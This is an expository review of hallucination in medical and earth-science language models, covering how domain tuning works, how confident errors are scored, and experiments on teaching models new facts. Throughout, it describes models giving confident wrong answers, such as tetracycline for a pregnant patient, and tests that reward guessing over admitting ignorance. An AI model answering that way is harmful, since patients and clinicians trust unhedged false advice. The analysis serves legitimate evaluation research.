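# Reliability of large language models in medicine and earth science, and the effect of domain instruction tuning on hallucination

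## Specialist language models and the errors that matter

A specialist language model is a large language model that developers have trained further on material from one expert field, such as medicine or earth science. Its *base model* is the general-purpose model they started from, whether or not that model already followed instructions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 260 language models for scientific fields, from mathematics to geoscience.

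Developers specialise a language model to give it more knowledge of a field, or to make it answer in the form that professionals expect. It is less clear how the extra training affects the model's mistakes. The mistakes that matter most are those a reader cannot spot. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* that language models' medical errors often come with correct clinical vocabulary and an apparently coherent argument. A patient may therefore be unable to catch them, and a doctor outside the specialty may not do much better.

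### How a general model becomes a specialist one

Every language model begins with pretraining. A neural network processes a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's billions of parameters, the numbers its behaviour depends on, so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). Anything the model stores about Lyme disease or glaciers is a by-product of this training. The pretrained model continues a text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

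Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on raw text from one field. To build K2, an early geoscience model, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters, on 5.5 billion tokens that included more than a million geoscience papers. They report that after this stage the model could continue a geoscience text but could not yet follow a request.

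Instruction tuning supplies that ability. Developers collect pairs of instructions and desired responses, then train the model to reproduce the responses. This is the most common form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training a model to reproduce given target answers. When the pairs come from a single field, this is called *domain instruction tuning*. K2 was tuned first on general instructions and then on GeoSignal, a set of just under 40,000 geoscience examples. Continued pretraining had adjusted all of K2's parameters, but the tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, in this case about six million.

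One medical pair consists of an instruction to answer truthfully, a question about what leads to genitourinary syndrome of menopause, and the unhedged response that low estradiol production leads to it. In an earth-science pair from *geosignal filtered*, a filtered copy of K2's tuning data, the question is whether total magnetic intensity falls under the broader concept of elements of the geomagnetic field. The response, also unhedged, is "True", followed by a definition of the term.

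Experts can write such pairs by hand, but this is slow and expensive, so developers look for existing material to convert. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction data for scientific models often derive from exam questions, which people or other language models then filter or expand. K2's developers converted database entries. On a web page about a sample of the mineral abelsonite, for example, they turned each field's name into a question and used its value as the answer. In medicine, researchers used the general model GPT-4 to generate the 52,000 tasks in MedInstruct-52k from 167 expert-written instructions, according to *Refining medical large language models* (Alqahtani et al., 2025), a review of thirteen instruction-tuned medical models. Because an exam key or a database field always holds an answer, pairs from such sources give a model very little practice in saying that it does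 not know.

Specialist training can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses general abilities as it learns new material. Developers usually counter this by mixing general-purpose examples, called replay data, into the specialist data. The training mix for the medical model Aloe, for instance, was eight parts medical data to one part general data.

Many developers then add preference training. People, or a model in their place, compare answers to the same question, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This stage mostly affects how answers are written. The developers of EVE, an earth-science model from a European Space Agency initiative, used it to refine formatting and style (Atrio, Lopez and colleagues, 2026, *EVE*).

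Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is an alternative that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A search program finds the passages in a document collection that best match a question and gives them to the model with the question. Without these passages, the model answers closed-book, using only what it stored in training. Retrieval makes updating easy, since a new clinical guideline only has to replace the old one in the collection. But the search may miss the right passage, or the collection may be out of date. Kim and colleagues also found that retrieval can help less when a model has trouble reconciling a retrieved passage with what it has stored. Developers often combine retrieval with tuning, as in EVE, a tuned model inside a retrieval system.

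### The main specialist models

Google built the closed medical models Med-PaLM (2022), Med-PaLM 2 (2023) and Med-Gemini (2024). Open medical models, whose parameters anyone can download, include Meditron and AlpaCare (both 2023) and Med42, Aloe and Me-LLaMA (all 2024). Google introduced MedGemma, a collection of medical variants of its open Gemma 3 model, in May 2025 and announced an update in January 2026 (Golden and Mahvar, 2026, *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*). Google offers MedGemma as a starting point and tells developers to validate it for each use. In earth science, K2 appeared in June 2023, and its makers call it the first large language model for geoscience. EVE, a 24-billion-parameter model built on Mistral Small 3.2 from the French company Mistral AI, followed in April 2026.

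Most of these models are built on open base models that are now several generations old. LLaMA-7B dates from early 2023 and Gemma 3 from early 2025. The leading general models of late 2026 are far stronger than any of them. An experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 can show how tuning affected that model, and perhaps how it affects small open models generally, but it is much weaker evidence of how the same training would affect a current frontier model.

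### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. Researchers define the term differently, so a hallucination rate means little without the definition used. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, applies it to information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable", which would include a true statement that nobody can trace to a source. Kim and colleagues use a still broader definition that covers any misleading medical content, including faulty diagnostic reasoning.

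Most of the literature distinguishes between model outputs that contradict a document the user supplied and those that contradict facts about the world. Researchers often call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, respectively.

Kim and colleagues illustrate conflict with a document through a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. A model that recommends amoxicillin, a penicillin, contradicts those notes. Another of their examples is less clear-cut. A clinical note records that a patient denied edema, which is swelling from trapped fluid anywhere in the body, and a model's summary states that she denied leg swelling. They count this as a hallucination because the note does not mention legs. A less strict reader might call it a loose paraphrase, so a study's error count can depend a good deal on who marks the errors.

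EVE's test set includes an example of an answer that conflicts with real-world facts. The question asks what advantages radar has over optical sensors for environmental monitoring. The marked answer begins by correctly explaining that radars emit their own signals. Then, among true sentences and in the same tone, it states that they cannot operate at night and work poorly in haze or smoke. Radar actually works day and night and penetrates cloud, haze and smoke, which is much of the reason for using it.

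A model can make an error about the world without making one against its source document. If it faithfully summarises an outdated guideline, for example, it may still give bad advice. Retrieval mainly addresses errors about the world, by giving the model text that contains the facts, but the model can then misreport that text. Domain instruction tuning could plausibly affect either kind of error, and a test of one provides little evidence about the other.

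### One question, four answers

Whether an answer is false is only part of what matters to its reader. Kim and colleagues reproduce a case in which a 24-year-old woman, 28 weeks pregnant, comes to an emergency department with fever and chills. Staff collect a specimen to test for Lyme disease, and the model is asked for the best next step. It recommends tetracycline, an antibiotic that doctors generally avoid at that stage of pregnancy, when amoxicillin would be safe and effective. The table shows that error alongside three invented replies.

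| Reply | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| Amoxicillin, which is safe and effective for Lyme disease in pregnancy. | Right |
| Tetracycline is the best next step. | Wrong and sure: a confident error |
| Possibly tetracycline, but I am not sure it is safe in pregnancy, so please check. | Wrong and hedged |
| I don't know which antibiotic is appropriate here. | Declined: an abstention |

A *confident error* is a wrong answer given without a warning, or with high stated or internal confidence, when the model could have hedged or declined. *Abstention* is declining to answer or saying that one does not know. The hedged reply names the same wrong drug as the confident one, but it gives the doctor a reason to check. The abstention offers no help but does no direct harm. An ordinary exam score counts all three replies as not correct.

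*Calibration* is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that is right on half its answers is perfectly calibrated if its confidence in each is 50%, while a model that is right nine times in ten is overconfident if it is always certain.

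*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier work that found larger models to be reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and able to judge their own answers to a useful degree. Later training can make calibration worse. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs.

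Abstention also bears on the dispute over whether hallucination can be eliminated. In 2024, Xu and colleagues used the theory of what computers can calculate to argue that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, if it has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be nearly useless as a medical adviser, but it shows that the number of false answers depends on when a model abstains as well as on what it has stored.

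### Two opposed expectations

Domain tuning might be expected to make errors rarer, because it adds knowledge that the base model lacks. Deng and colleagues attribute the weakness of general models in geoscience to training collections that seldom contain geoscience data. Kalai and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this would matter. They show that for arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a pattern, a calibrated pretrained model's rate of false statements should be at least about the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Many details in medicine and earth science are arbitrary in the same way, such as a rare drug interaction or the place where a mineral was first found. Training that repeats those details often enough should lower the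 minimum error rate.

Tuning might also help without adding facts. A base model may have stored the name of the right drug and still fail to produce it because it misreads a clinical request or answers a different question. Alqahtani et al. conclude that carefully curated instruction data can greatly improve medical models, partly by bringing their responses closer to what clinicians ask for.

One could also expect the opposite, that tuning makes a model sound expert about facts it has not stored. When a training pair contains an answer that is new to the base model, training pushes the model towards that answer. The model can memorise the fact, but it can also learn to give specific, assured replies to all questions of that type, including those for which it has no stored fact. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information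 at first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it.

K2's makers concluded that a model gains knowledge mainly during continued pretraining, while supervised fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to express that knowledge. If so, tuning could help a model use what it learned in continued pretraining. But a developer who skips continued pretraining and only tunes on question-answer pairs may get a model that has learned how to answer without gaining much of the knowledge. K2's makers measured exam accuracy under different choices of training data and did not count false statements, so their finding suggests a mechanism but leaves its effect on hallucination open. Alqahtani et al. raise a related concern that instruction-tuned medical models often respond to surface patterns and can change their answers when a question is reworded but its meaning stays the same.

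Human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how preference training can pass that preference on to a model. Some scoring methods also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with identical knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The second scores higher on any test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for an error or an "I don't know". Medical developers have relied heavily on exam-style question sets such as MedQA, and a team that keeps whichever version of its model scores best on them may be unintentionally selecting for guessing.

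Both expectations can come true in the same model. Suppose a base model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. After tuning, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The extra correct answers may come from more knowledge or only from better guessing, but the number of wrong answers has doubled.

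## How confident errors are counted

Suppose a developer gives a medical model the same 100 questions before and after domain instruction tuning. Before tuning, the model answers 60 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Afterwards it answers 68 correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 2. The tuning improved the model by one common measure and made it worse by another.

### Accuracy and guess rate

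Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Here it rises from 60% to 68%. Because errors and refusals count the same, the 20 additional wrong answers do not affect the figure.

To calculate the guess rate, testers set aside the questions the model got right. They then work out how often it gave a wrong answer to the rest instead of declining:

guess rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + declined)

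Before tuning this is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. After tuning it is 30 ÷ 32, or 94%.

The guess rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one. Some testers call it the hallucination rate, which is easy to misread as the share of answers that are false. The tuned model's guess rate is 94%, but 31% of its answers were wrong (30 of 98), up from 14% (10 of 70) before tuning. A doctor who wants to know how often an answer on the screen will be wrong needs these lower percentages. The guess rate can mislead if it appears alone. A model that gets one question wrong and declines the other 99 is useless, yet its guess rate is 1%, while a model that gets 99 right and one wrong has a guess rate of 100%.

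### Scores with a penalty for wrong answers

A single score can combine the two measures by subtracting something for each error. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *k* points, then

score = right − *k* × wrong

If the penalty for a wrong answer is *k* points, the model in the example scores 60 − 10*k* before tuning and 68 − 30*k* afterwards. Tuning therefore raises the score when *k* is below 0.4 and lowers it when *k* is above 0.4. With a penalty of one point, the score falls from 50 to 38.

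The figure of 0.4 is 8 divided by 20, because tuning produced 8 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. A bad suggestion may do little harm to someone who is brainstorming possible diagnoses and will check each one. For a patient reading about drug doses at home, one wrong answer could easily outweigh several right ones. The choice of *k* is therefore a judgement about harm, and two testers who choose different values can rank the same pair of models differently without either making a mistake.

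### Calibration error

Penalty scores treat every wrong answer alike, whether the model's confidence in it was high or low. Calibration error takes that confidence into account. Testers can measure confidence by asking the model for a percentage, reading the probability the model assigns to its answer, or repeating the question many times and counting how often the answer recurs. These methods can give quite different figures for the same answer.

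The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = (n₁/N) × |a₁ − c₁| + (n₂/N) × |a₂ − c₂| + …

Here N is the total number of answers, n₁ is the number of answers in the first group, a₁ is the share of those answers that were right, and c₁ is their average confidence.

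Suppose the example model gave 50 of its 70 answers with 90% confidence before tuning, and 45 of them (90%) were right. It gave the other 20 with 70% confidence, and 15 (75%) were right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are zero and five points, so the calibration error, which is their weighted average, is 1.4 points. After tuning, the model gives all 98 answers with 90% confidence, but 69% are right, so the calibration error is about 21 points.

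A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence scores are useful. If the tuned model gave every answer 69% confidence, its ECE would be almost zero, but readers could not tell which answers to check. ECE also ignores whether confidence is too high or too low, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. The calculation usually excludes refusals.

### Checking a text claim by claim

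The measures described so far suit questions with one short answer. A patient leaflet or a summary of research on glaciers contains dozens of statements, and some may be true and others false. Min and colleagues introduced FActScore for such texts in 2023. A language model splits the text into short statements, each with one piece of information, and a checker looks up each statement in a chosen source. The score is the share of statements that the source supports. Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source.

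The sentence "Amoxicillin, a penicillin, treats Lyme disease and is safe in pregnancy" would yield three claims: that amoxicillin is a penicillin, that it treats Lyme disease, and that it is safe in pregnancy. If a model wrote "tetracycline" instead of "amoxicillin", the claim about Lyme disease would still count as correct, but the other two would count as errors.

Suppose the example model's essays contain 70 claims in total before tuning, of which the source supports 60, and 98 afterwards, of which it supports 68. FActScore then falls from 86% to 69%. FActScore measures precision, the share of claims that the source supports, so a model that writes only two safe sentences can score 100%. The average excludes prompts that the model declines.

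VeriScore, which Song and colleagues published in 2024, extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out advice such as "speak to your midwife if you feel worse", and checks them against web search results instead of a fixed encyclopedia. To credit responses for saying enough, it also measures recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target number, K, up to a maximum of 100%. Testers typically set K to the median number of claims in the responses they are comparing. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either is low.

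With K at 84, halfway between 70 and 98, the example model's score falls only from 78% to 75%. If K were above 140, the tuned model would have the higher score. A high length target works much like a low penalty for errors, because it makes extra claims worth the risk.

Both methods depend on the sources they check against. A true statement about a rare mineral may fail because nothing in the collection mentions it, and a false one may pass if the search returns a bad web page. Neither method detects omissions, so a leaflet on a blood thinner that never mentions bleeding could get full marks. SciFactCheck, a test of science-tuned models, also scores their citations.

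### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues support their comparison of two equally knowledgeable models with a short proof that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because any plausible guess has some chance of earning the point. They argue that such grading is a main reason models keep guessing.

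Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro and the software-repair test SWE-bench. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark responses on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" might still get a lower mark than a passable answer containing a falsehood. They conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't change much while the main benchmarks continue to favour guessing.

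Their remedy is to put a penalty into the existing tests and tell the model about it. The instructions would ask it to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a threshold such as 75%, and would state that a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, and zero from declining. The expression is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the threshold. At *t* = 75% the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula.) The table applies several thresholds to the example.

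| Threshold *t* | Penalty per wrong answer | Score before tuning | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 57.5 | 60.5 |
| 29% | 0.4 | 56 | 56 |
| 50% | 1 | 50 | 38 |
| 75% | 3 | 30 | −22 |
| 90% | 9 | −30 | −202 |

Tuning increased the number of answers by 28 and the number of correct answers by 8, so the break-even threshold is 8 ÷ 28, or 29%. The extra answers are worth having only for someone who would accept advice that is right 29% of the time.

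Some human exams use penalties of this kind, including entrance exams in India and, in the past, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the threshold should appear in the question. If testers keep it secret, each model has to strike some balance between answering and declining, and no model will be best for every penalty unless it is always right. With a stated threshold, one model could do well at every penalty by declining more often as the threshold rises, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

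The proof about grading is hard to dispute, but the claim about cause is weaker. The causal claim assumes that training pushes models towards whatever popular tests reward, which is plausible but not established by the proof. Kalai's co-author Santosh Vempala described the work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies with the question and the user, so any threshold in a general test is somewhat arbitrary.

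Another difficulty is that some confident errors do not seem to come from a lack of knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a short biography that fitted two similar scientists, then a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked the models to choose between the two. The researchers also asked separately for each fact needed to make that choice. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% in the main setting. Models still made many errors when they had answered the separate factual questions correctly.

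Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to strong associations from pretraining. A prompt that mentions special relativity may lead a model to answer "Einstein" even though the prompt states that the physicist in question did *not* formulate it. Kalai and colleagues' proof about scoring would still hold, but this explanation limits what their remedy could achieve. A penalty for wrong answers discourages low-confidence answers but has little effect on confident errors. The term "guess rate" is also slightly misleading, because its numerator includes every wrong answer, even confident errors that aren't guesses.

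### Med-HALT, an early medical test

*Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023) was the first widely used attempt to measure medical hallucination. It uses multiple-choice questions from medical exams in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States, altered to expose unfounded confidence.

In the false-confidence test, the model gets a question and a randomly chosen option presented as the correct answer, and must judge whether that answer is right and explain why. In the none-of-the-above test, Pal and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the above", so a model that picks the most familiar-looking option gets the question wrong. Each of these tests has 18,866 questions. The fake-question test has 1,858 absurd or invented questions, some written by human experts and the rest by GPT-3.5, which the model should identify as fake.

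Four further tests measure recall of the medical literature, using 4,916 records from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The model must give a paper's title from its identification number or link, or give the link from the title or abstract. It can also reply that the paper does not exist. These tests target invented references, a well-known type of hallucination, though hardly any doctor would need a model to recall PubMed numbers.

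Pal and colleagues tested several general models and versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions. They concluded that this tuning made hallucination harder to control, with the largest effect in Meta's Llama-2 models. The table gives average accuracy in each group of tests.

| Base model | Reasoning tests: base → tuned | Recall tests: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 72% → 11% | 8% → 13% |
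| Llama-2 13B | 55% → 21% | 10% → 20% |
| Llama-2 7B | 43% → 18% | 1% → 11% |
| Falcon 40B | 59% → 52% | 30% → 30% |
| MPT 7B | 23% → 16% | 25% → 20% |

The falls in the reasoning column are very large, but the recall column does not fit the conclusion, since all three Llama-2 models did better there after tuning. The reasoning tests may also not have measured hallucination alone, because the models had to reply in a strict computer-readable format. The scoring program could not read the tuned Llama-2 70B's replies to 41% of the false-confidence questions and 25% of the none-of-the-above questions, and Pal and colleagues counted these as failures to follow instructions.

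Every reply to the fake questions was readable, so format cannot explain the same model's fall from 97% to 5% on them. However, a model that called every question fake would score 100% on that test, so the base model's high score may reflect a tendency to reject questions. In the recall results, Falcon 40B scored exactly 40.46% on three of the four tasks, and MPT 7B scored the same on one of them. Real recall probably would not produce identical scores, but they would occur if the models gave a fixed reply that was right for 40.46% of the records.

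The prompt also had a large effect on scores. On a sample of the questions, GPT-3.5 scored 7% with no worked examples in the prompt and improved when Pal and colleagues added a few. Some of the apparent hallucinations therefore probably occurred because the task was unclear.

Med-HALT also has a penalty score, which adds one point for a right answer and subtracts a quarter of a point for a wrong one. The average can't be higher than 1, or 100 as a percentage, yet the paper reports 188.66 for Llama-2 70B on the none-of-the-above test. Its lowest reported scores are also below what the formula allows, so only the accuracies are usable. The penalty is also mild. Blind guessing on a question with four options still averages about 0.06 points, so a model gains nothing by declining to answer.

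All these models are now obsolete. Pal and colleagues studied general tuning, and the Llama-2 chat versions had also gone through preference training. The results can't show what medical tuning does, but several later experiments with medical training data use Med-HALT as a test.

### AA-Omniscience and current models

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of their developers, built AA-Omniscience to count refusals separately from errors. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. A program based on GPT-5 used authoritative publications to write questions intended to test facts that only an expert would know. Models answer without consulting outside sources. The prompt states that admitting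 ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it does not mention a penalty.

A second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the replies into four categories. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in a particular unit, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues then calculate two figures:

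Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The index is a penalty score with *k* set to 1. In the running example, it would drop from 50 to 38. The hallucination rate is the guess rate with partly correct answers added to the denominator, so it is slightly lower than the guess rate whenever a model gives such answers.

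When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. A program that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. GPT-5 had one of the highest accuracies, 39%, but a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%. Among open models, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were clearly more accurate but not consistently less likely to guess.

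Models have since improved greatly. A revised version from October 2026 drops questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at a high reasoning setting. For OpenAI's newest models, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. These models are among the strongest available, so the wide spread suggests that a high hallucination rate is not simply a sign of a weak model.

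Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, led the leaderboard on accuracy with 68% and had a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions. That implies a hallucination rate of 22 ÷ 32, or roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on fewer than 5%. Fable 5.1 thus gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 is the better model if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than roughly half a point, and Carbon is better if the penalty is larger. This is nearly the same choice as in the tuning example, but between two leading general models.

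Guess rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Those figures come from the earlier version of the test, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that the rate has risen again. The drop shows that a developer can substantially reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. A domain-tuned model's high guess rate may therefore be due more to its particular training recipe than to any unavoidable effect of specialisation.

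Refusals now also affect the Intelligence Index, a prominent overall ranking of models by Artificial Analysis (2026). The index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination, measured as one minus the hallucination rate. The model in the tuning example would earn 9.75 of those 15 points before tuning and about 7.1 afterwards. This scoring partly follows the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, although the prompt that Jackson and colleagues published gives the model no threshold.

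Few results are available for health. In the 2025 version, Jackson and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4 had the best net score in health and in science, engineering and mathematics, while Claude 4.1 Opus led overall. The current leaderboard shows each field's scores relative to the best and worst models in that field, so it ranks the models but doesn't show how often they make confident medical errors. Outside researchers can't easily calculate that rate from the original test's public questions, because Jackson and colleagues warn that this 10% sample is too small to judge a single field.

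### What multiple-choice tests and AI judges miss

The multiple-choice exams that medical developers rely on would reward guessing even more than the running example does. Suppose each question has four options and the untuned model has to answer the 30 questions it would rather decline. It would get seven or eight of them right by chance, for a total of 67 or 68. The tuned model scored 68, so its whole gain in accuracy could come from being willing to guess rather than from new medical knowledge.

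A model can also reach the right answer by ruling out the other three options, but patients and doctors rarely supply a list of options. Scoring normally covers only the chosen letter, so a false explanation for a correct choice does not lower the score. A high score also does not mean that the model's knowledge is stable. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports a median score of 86% on the MedQA exam questions, yet a median of 94% of the correct answers became wrong under deliberately misleading alterations.

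Free-text answers avoid these problems but need a grader. Human experts are slow and expensive, so testers mostly use another language model. Jackson and colleagues chose theirs because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did, but its written instructions are not fully consistent. They require a number to match the reference answer to the last significant figure, but list 1.75 metres as acceptable when the reference is 1.73. Under the same instructions, 100.2 million is acceptable for 100 million, but 28.1 million is only partly correct for 28 million.

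Under the same instructions, a reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two possible names counts as not attempted, even though one of the names is right. This is reasonable for a quiz, but in a clinic a doctor might act on the first name in the list, and a hedged suggestion of the wrong drug would be counted as a harmless refusal.

A judge that marks some wrong answers as correct will favour the model that guesses more. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model judges sometimes mark a bluff as correct. If the judge in the tuning example passed one wrong answer in ten, the untuned model would be credited with 61 correct answers instead of 60, and the tuned model with 71 instead of 68. The apparent gain from tuning would grow from 8 points to 10.

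Severity is even harder to measure. A judge that only compares replies with an answer key treats recommending tetracycline to a pregnant woman and misdating the discovery of a mineral as equal errors. Testers could weight errors by likely harm, but someone with clinical knowledge would first have to set the weights.

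## Controlled experiments on teaching a model new facts

A base model already knows some of the facts in a medical or earth-science training set, and others are new to it. Several research teams have tested the effect of new facts by controlling how many a model learns. They mostly used short general-knowledge questions, such as which country a town is in, for which it is fairly easy to check what the model knew beforehand.

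The teams found that a model can lose old facts when it learns new ones. For example, after learning that an unfamiliar town is in Greece, it might place Milan there too. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

One possible explanation is that the model learns a habit of answering whether or not it has stored the fact. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) gives some support for this. In its experiments, models' wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the responses in their unfamiliar training examples. If those responses had been "I don't know", the models should have learned to say that instead.

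A model also has limited storage, so new facts may push out old ones. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) puts the capacity at about two bits of knowledge per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6. Even at two bits, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A few thousand new facts should fit easily, unless pretraining has already filled the space.

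The last is interference. If a model represents similar things in overlapping ways, changing its parameters to add a fact about one town will also change its answers about similar towns.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) worked out what each explanation predicts and pointed out that more than one could be true.

| Explanation | What should determine the damage |
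|---|---|
| Habit | Whether the training set includes unknown facts, whatever they are about |
| Storage | How many new facts the model learns, with losses spread over all its knowledge |
| Interference | How closely the new facts resemble old ones, with losses mainly among similar facts |

### Mixing known and unknown facts

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, and questions generated from the public database Wikidata.

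They first tested which answers the model already knew. For each question they made ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples of the same type. For each prompt they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, and 16 more answers drawn with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question and more than 15 million overall. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

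| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never right, but a random draw sometimes was | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
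| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The sorting is not perfect, because only answers that matched the reference exactly counted as correct. When the researchers checked 100 answers marked wrong, ten were paraphrases of the right answer or broader or narrower versions of it. The Unknown label was still mostly sound, since even after tuning, no model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

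Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 examples each, with different shares of Unknown facts. They trained a model on each set for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time it could reproduce every training answer. They also recorded its performance at the early-stopping point, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

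Accuracy fell by up to 14 points as the share of Unknown examples rose. To test whether this was only because there were fewer Known examples to learn from, the researchers also trained models with the Unknown examples removed. Removing them made almost no difference at the early-stopping point, but after 50 epochs the models that had trained on Unknown examples were clearly less accurate. Those models learned the Known examples much faster, so by the early-stopping point they had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones, and their accuracy suffered later as they learned the remaining Unknown examples.

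The researchers summarised the pattern with a fitted line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the number of Known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the whole training set, and *U* is the same fraction for Unknown examples. The linear fit accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

If a training set is half Unknown and the model has learned all the Known examples but none of the Unknown ones, *K* is 0.5 and *U* is 0, so the line predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or 40.55%. Once the model has learned everything, *U* is also 0.5 and the prediction drops by 4.15 points to 36.4%. The predicted loss from learning the new facts is therefore slightly larger than the gain from learning the Known ones. In the experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early-stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The line's predictions are more than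 two points too low at both stages, but the predicted fall of 4.15 points is very close to the measured fall of 4.2.

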